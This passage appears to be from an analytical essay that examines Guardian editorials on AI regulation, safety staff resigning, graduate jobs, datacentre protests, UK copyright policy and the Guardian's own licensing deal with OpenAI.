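This is a fair criticism of the Guardian's metaphor, but it does little to weaken the complaint about the white paper. A government can promote a technology for years and still fail to give its regulators the power to control it. If the state helped to create the danger, it has a greater duty to deal with it.

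The Guardian's May 2026 leader takes both views. Its standfirst describes digital tools as "running ahead of regulators" (The Guardian, 2026), which repeats the argument that law lags behind technology. Yet the article calls the spread of facial recognition "a choice, not an inevitability", much as Doezema and Frahm would. The two views are compatible if one part of government buys the cameras faster than another can write rules for them.

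### Burnham's call for human control

AI was not a priority for Andy Burnham when he was about to succeed Starmer in 2026, according to the journalist Rowland Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. It had clearly become one by 30 November 2026, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

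The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

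Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Searches in early December found no Guardian leader on the speech. By the standards the Guardian set in April 2023, Burnham does better than Sunak on money, since the latest Budget put another £500m into testing advanced AI and defending public services against cyberattacks. He does less well on powers. The Prime Minister's Office says that he has "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The Guardian expected voluntary restraint of this kind to fail under competition.

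The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. These duties fall mainly on organisations that attackers might target with AI. A bill aimed at AI developers was already before Parliament. UnHerd (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September, which calls for controls prohibiting the development of superintelligent systems.

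## Company power, jobs and copyright

Several Guardian editorials attribute the harms of AI to its owners and how they hope to make money from it. The most direct is *The Guardian view on AI*, published on 15 February 2026 after a week of departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It argues that companies under pressure to earn money push safety aside.

### The safety staff who quit

The Guardian's best witness was Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Hitzig compared the company's course to Facebook's and said that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the promise to weaken because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its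 own rules". She knew the company from inside, but her forecast is not evidence that OpenAI had already broken its promise.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic is weaker evidence for the Guardian's argument. Sharma, a senior safety researcher, wrote in his letter of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but he was worried about "interconnected crises" well beyond AI and planned to study poetry. Tech Brew's account of the letter doesn't attribute the pressure to profit. OpenAI's decision that week to dissolve a seven-person team is more directly relevant. The team's job was to keep the company's development of advanced AI true to its founding aim of benefiting humanity. Its leader said the team's research was "wrapping up".

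The Guardian also pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to produce sexualised images of real women. xAI at first responded by limiting image-making to paying customers, so for a time it was charging for the feature that had caused the harm.

The editorial compared AI with tobacco, where profit had distorted companies' judgement, and with the financial crisis of 2008. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because cigarette makers spent decades denying the dangers of smoking. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that week that its latest model showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including support for chemical weapons development. But it kept selling the model, so disclosing the danger did not stop the company from profiting.

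The comparison with the 2008 financial crisis is about dependence. Banks took risks for short-term gain, regulators let them, and the losses reached people who had never dealt with those banks. AI companies could do similar damage if hospitals and government departments came to rely on a few of their models, which is why the Guardian warns in the standfirst about technology that is "too big to fail".

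### Whether AI can make a profit

The editorial said safety staff were under pressure because AI companies were spending investors' money fast and it was not yet clear how the technology would earn profits.

Investors have since become more confident about Anthropic. On 19 November 2026 it sold about $81bn of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and it was valued at roughly $1.75tn on its first day of trading (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). In August, Schneier and Sanders had proposed public ownership of Anthropic and OpenAI if the markets rejected them, which has not happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's prospects look less certain. Fortune (December 2026) headlined an article "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..."

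None of this settles whether AI is profitable. A share price reflects what investors expect, and a company can increase its revenue every month and still lose money if training and running its models costs more than it charges customers. Still, the Guardian's doubt about how AI could earn money looks weaker than it did in February.

The editorial's case for regulation holds even if AI companies become very profitable. The tobacco companies had plenty of money when they misled smokers. Profit might let an AI company spend more on safety, but its shareholders would also have more to lose from a delayed product.

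### Graduates and entry-level work

In April 2023, The Guardian initially worried about vast, unspecified job losses. By July 2025, its concern had narrowed to new graduates. *The Guardian view on the graduate jobs crunch* (The Guardian, 2025) cited figures from the job-search site Indeed showing 33% fewer jobs advertised for recent graduates than a year before. Companies were using AI for the summarising and research that many graduates used to do when they started work. IBM's human resources department had handed 94% of its routine tasks to AI.

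The Guardian attributed part of the fall to a general slowdown in hiring and wrote only that AI "may be beginning" to affect entry-level professional jobs. The IBM figure measures tasks, not jobs, so a department can automate most of its routine work without cutting staff.

American evidence from 2026 supports the worry about young people. "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% a year earlier. It did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. The Banque de France's "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026) also reported that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations,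 with no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy. Britain's economy may be weak too. The University of Bath's *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* reports 707,000 vacancies between May and July 2026, the fewest in more than five years.

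If employers keep their staff but stop recruiting, AI can keep many people from getting a job without causing many layoffs. Economists and graduates can therefore both be right when they disagree about its effect on employment. The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, who saw "no sign in the data" that AI was putting anyone out of work, and a professor who called the market for graduates "grim".

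A firm can save money by not training junior staff and hope to hire people its rivals have trained. If every firm does this, there will eventually be few experienced people to hire. The Guardian called such savings shortsighted and asked businesses and government to give graduates openings, but it did not say how. The government's plan to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills would not be enough, because training does not create demand for labour, as the University of Bath article says of technical education.

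### The Luddites and the TUC

In September 2025, *The Guardian view on AI and jobs* asked who decides how employers use new technology. It drew on E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* for its history of the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century and whose name became an insult for anyone who dislikes technology. Thompson denied that they were "blindly resisting machinery" and argued that they opposed an economic doctrine that ignored what the machines did to their lives. His view contrasts with that of the early Manchester Guardian, which opposed limits on factory hours.

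The Guardian saw the same powerlessness in photographers, coders and writers. It wanted the people affected by AI to have a say, but did not want to keep the technology out. Thompson's argument does not show that Britain should have kept the machines out either. The TUC had published a "worker-first" strategy for AI, saying that "unmanaged disruption is not inevitable or acceptable". The Guardian endorsed its call for employees to be heard when companies introduce new technology. It thought this would also help growth, since care workers, for example, know best what AI could do for social care and where it is dangerous.

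Consulting workers does little for graduates who haven't been hired, though the evidence of harm is clearest for them. They are not employees, so no one consults them. Existing staff may prefer an employer to stop recruiting if that protects their own jobs. The Guardian asked for workers' voices to "be heard", which leaves open what should happen if managers listen and go ahead anyway.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom The Guardian had cited in August, thinks companies can choose between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and are mostly choosing the second. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than $1tn to the world economy over ten years, while Goldman Sachs forecast about $7tn. The two claims are compatible, because a machine can replace a worker while doing the job only slightly more cheaply, in which case the worker loses a living and society gains little. He based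 his estimate on much weaker systems than those of 2026, so it may prove too low.

### Dependence on American companies

Britain's Labour government wanted American investment in AI. In September 2025, as President Trump began a state visit, companies including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI pledged £31bn ($42.3bn), according to Nolan (2025) in *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments*. Microsoft pledged £22bn of this.

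The Guardian had set out its objection a month before, in *The Guardian view on Britain’s AI strategy*. It argued that Britain would supply data from the health service and local councils, along with electricity and labour, while American companies would use them to improve their models and would keep the profits. Cecilia Rikap, a researcher at University College London, calls this "extractivism". The newspaper also doubted that the strategy would create many jobs, since a datacentre employs only about 50 people. It wanted a publicly owned cloud, money for open-source models and institutions that could steer the technology. Without these, it warned, Britain would become a "well-governed client state in someone else’s digital empire".

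The September editorial cited Nick Clegg in support, a former deputy prime minister who had become a senior executive at Meta. In The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?*, Clegg calls Britain "a kind of vassal state, technologically". *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, calls the deal a win for Labour's ambitions but warns that it may weaken Britain's power to regulate.

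Chatham House argued in July 2026 that Britain's gains would depend on whether it had the energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories to turn cheap AI into output, rather than on which models it could use. On that view, who owns the models matters less, and money for a public cloud would be better spent on power lines. But even a country with good factories is exposed if it rents all its AI and the supplier raises the price or withdraws the service. The Guardian did not estimate the cost of its alternative, so readers cannot tell whether the protection is worth paying for.

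The newspaper took its moral claim to a share of the profits from another economist, Mariana Mazzucato. Like Doezema and Frahm, she traces AI partly to state investment. The September editorial concluded from this that governments should manage AI for the common good. State investment alone is not enough to justify that conclusion, because states also paid for much of the early internet and then let companies run it.

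### The datacentre protests

Opposition to the companies has been most effective where they build datacentres. In April 2026, *The Guardian view on AI politics* described an alliance against American datacentres that ranged from Texas Republicans to Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator. Campaigners complained of higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies, and in 2025 they had blocked or suspended projects worth an estimated $156bn. When Washington threatened to withhold money from states that put up obstacles, Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, called it an attempt to "kneecap the states and let big tech write the rules".

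The editorial interpreted the protests as a sign of a wider revolt. It cited a Pew Research Center study in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of Americans generally, thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) similarly argues that disputes over land have become a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life. Election results have since supported the Guardian's view. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against datacentres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026).

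Some of the complaints may be exaggerated. *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.* says that the big companies often use far less electricity and water than the public believes. But more efficient cooling will not end the protests if they are really about jobs and the companies' power.

Blocking datacentres might also do little to limit the power of the companies behind them. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, a signed Guardian column, Schneier and Sanders (2026) applaud the protesters but worry that the buildings distract from the concentration of wealth and political influence. If one county refuses planning permission, the company can build in the next. The editorial presented the protests as a warning to Silicon Valley, but didn't say what citizens who wanted to "take back control" should ask for beyond environmental safeguards.

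### Copyright and the opt-out

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception that would let AI developers train their models on any work they could lawfully access, unless its owner had opted out. Ministers said that nobody was sure how the existing law applied to training, and that this uncertainty discouraged investment and made it hard for owners to control their work.

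The Guardian opposed the plan in January 2025, in *The Guardian view on AI and copyright law*. It said that Britain has protected authors since the Statute of Anne in 1710, and that the government was reversing that law by making owners object and then trace what had become of their work. Writer Beware's *Turning Copyright on Its Head* makes the same complaint. Objecting is also difficult in practice, because a photographer can put a notice on her own website but not on every site that has copied the picture.

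The editorial's analogies are weaker than its main point. It repeated the novelist Kate Mosse's comparison of AI to a thief who takes all the Mars bars in a shop because nobody told him not to. Unlike the shop, which can no longer sell the stolen bars, a novelist still has the novel after a company copies it. Her loss comes later, if the model's writing competes with hers or if she never receives a fee she could have charged.

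The Guardian also noted that musicians may record a faithful cover of a song without permission if they pay royalties. This rule separates permission from payment, so it points to an alternative to opting in or opting out. Parliament could let developers train on everything but require them to pay for it. The newspaper did not pursue the idea, although it would fit the words "big tech must pay" in the headline.

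Developers argue that they cannot seek permission for the enormous amount of text a model needs, and that a model learns patterns instead of reselling the works. In the United States they claim fair use, a legal defence for some unlicensed copying. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, notes that the US government backed that position in court in September 2026. American courts then had 142 such cases, and Butterick, a lawyer, was acting for the plaintiffs in eight. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* adds that, to compete, Britain must remain an attractive place to develop AI.

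Another objection is that licensing would not save artists. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* predicts that the payments would be very small, since a fee spread over millions of works leaves little for each. That is a good reason to doubt that copyright can replace a lost livelihood, but it doesn't justify letting companies pay nothing.

The government's opt-out plan has critics with quite different aims, and some of them want a simpler rule. *Copyright and AI in the UK*, an article in the legal journal GRUR International, calls the plan a "missed opportunity" to adopt an innovation policy that avoids the problems of reserving rights.

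The filmmaker and peer Beeban Kidron tried to settle the matter by amending the government's data bill. Her *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill* explains that the amendments would have kept AI firms' duty to seek a licence and made web scrapers linked to Britain obey the law. The Lords accepted them in January 2025. A later version would have required firms to disclose which copyrighted works they had used, but MPs voted against it, UnHerd reported. The bill became law on 19 June 2025, which Mosse treats as a betrayal of the creative industries in *Kate Mosse's diary* (2025).

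Disclosure matters under either system. An author who does not know that a company has used her book cannot charge for it or check that the company has respected her refusal. By rejecting the amendment, MPs left authors without information they would have needed even under the government's plan.

The Guardian returned to the subject on 13 March 2026, in *The Guardian view on changes to copyright laws*. The Guardian (2026) reported that publishers' books at the London Book Fair carried "Human Authored" stamps, which the Society of Authors called a "sticking plaster" in the absence of labels on AI-made work. The scheme again leaves the effort to the author. The headline put authors "over big tech", a firmer ranking than in January 2025, when the newspaper asked for an agreement that would let both industries flourish, though it also wanted to protect creators "at all costs". News publishers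 may get some help from competition law, as Lewis (2026) reports in *Editorial* that the Competition and Markets Authority moved that summer to protect them from some effects of AI.

### The Guardian's deal with OpenAI

The Guardian has its own stake in the dispute because it owns a large archive of copyrighted journalism. On 14 February 2025, weeks after the first of these copyright editorials, its publisher announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT would show users extended summaries of Guardian reporting, with attribution and links, and that the Guardian would use ChatGPT Enterprise to develop new products. Press Gazette, which covers the news trade, reported that the Guardian would receive compensation. Neither source gave a sum or said whether OpenAI could train models on the archive.

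The day before the deal, the publisher had also joined a legal action against Cohere, a Canadian AI company accused of using publishers' content without authorisation. ChatGPT was already summarising Guardian articles, sometimes without a link, and the deal meant the publisher would be paid for some of that use.

The January 2025 editorial does not disclose that the Guardian owns copyrights whose value depends on the law under discussion. The editorials of July, August and September 2025 and April 2026 do not mention the partnership, although the July one names ChatGPT and the September one condemns the unlicensed use of creative work. The newspaper could easily have disclosed these interests in a sentence.

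The deal is consistent with the editorials, which asked AI companies to pay for what they use, as OpenAI was doing. There is also little sign that it made the newspaper kinder to OpenAI, given what it wrote a year later about advertising in ChatGPT. Any bias is more likely to favour copyright owners, since a publisher can charge more for a licence if the law requires developers to buy one. Supporters of looser rules have interests too. Lewis notes that Tony Blair's institute receives large sums from Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the technology company Oracle.

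These interests are a reason to check each side's arguments, though the argument about disclosure is sound whoever makes it. The Guardian's interest shows more in what its copyright editorials leave out. The Guardian writes about protecting creators, but a licence fee goes to the copyright owner, which for a staff journalist's work is usually the employer. A freelance photographer usually can't negotiate with OpenAI or join a lawsuit, as a company the size of the Guardian can. Neither OpenAI in its announcement nor Press Gazette in its report said whether any of the money goes to the journalists.
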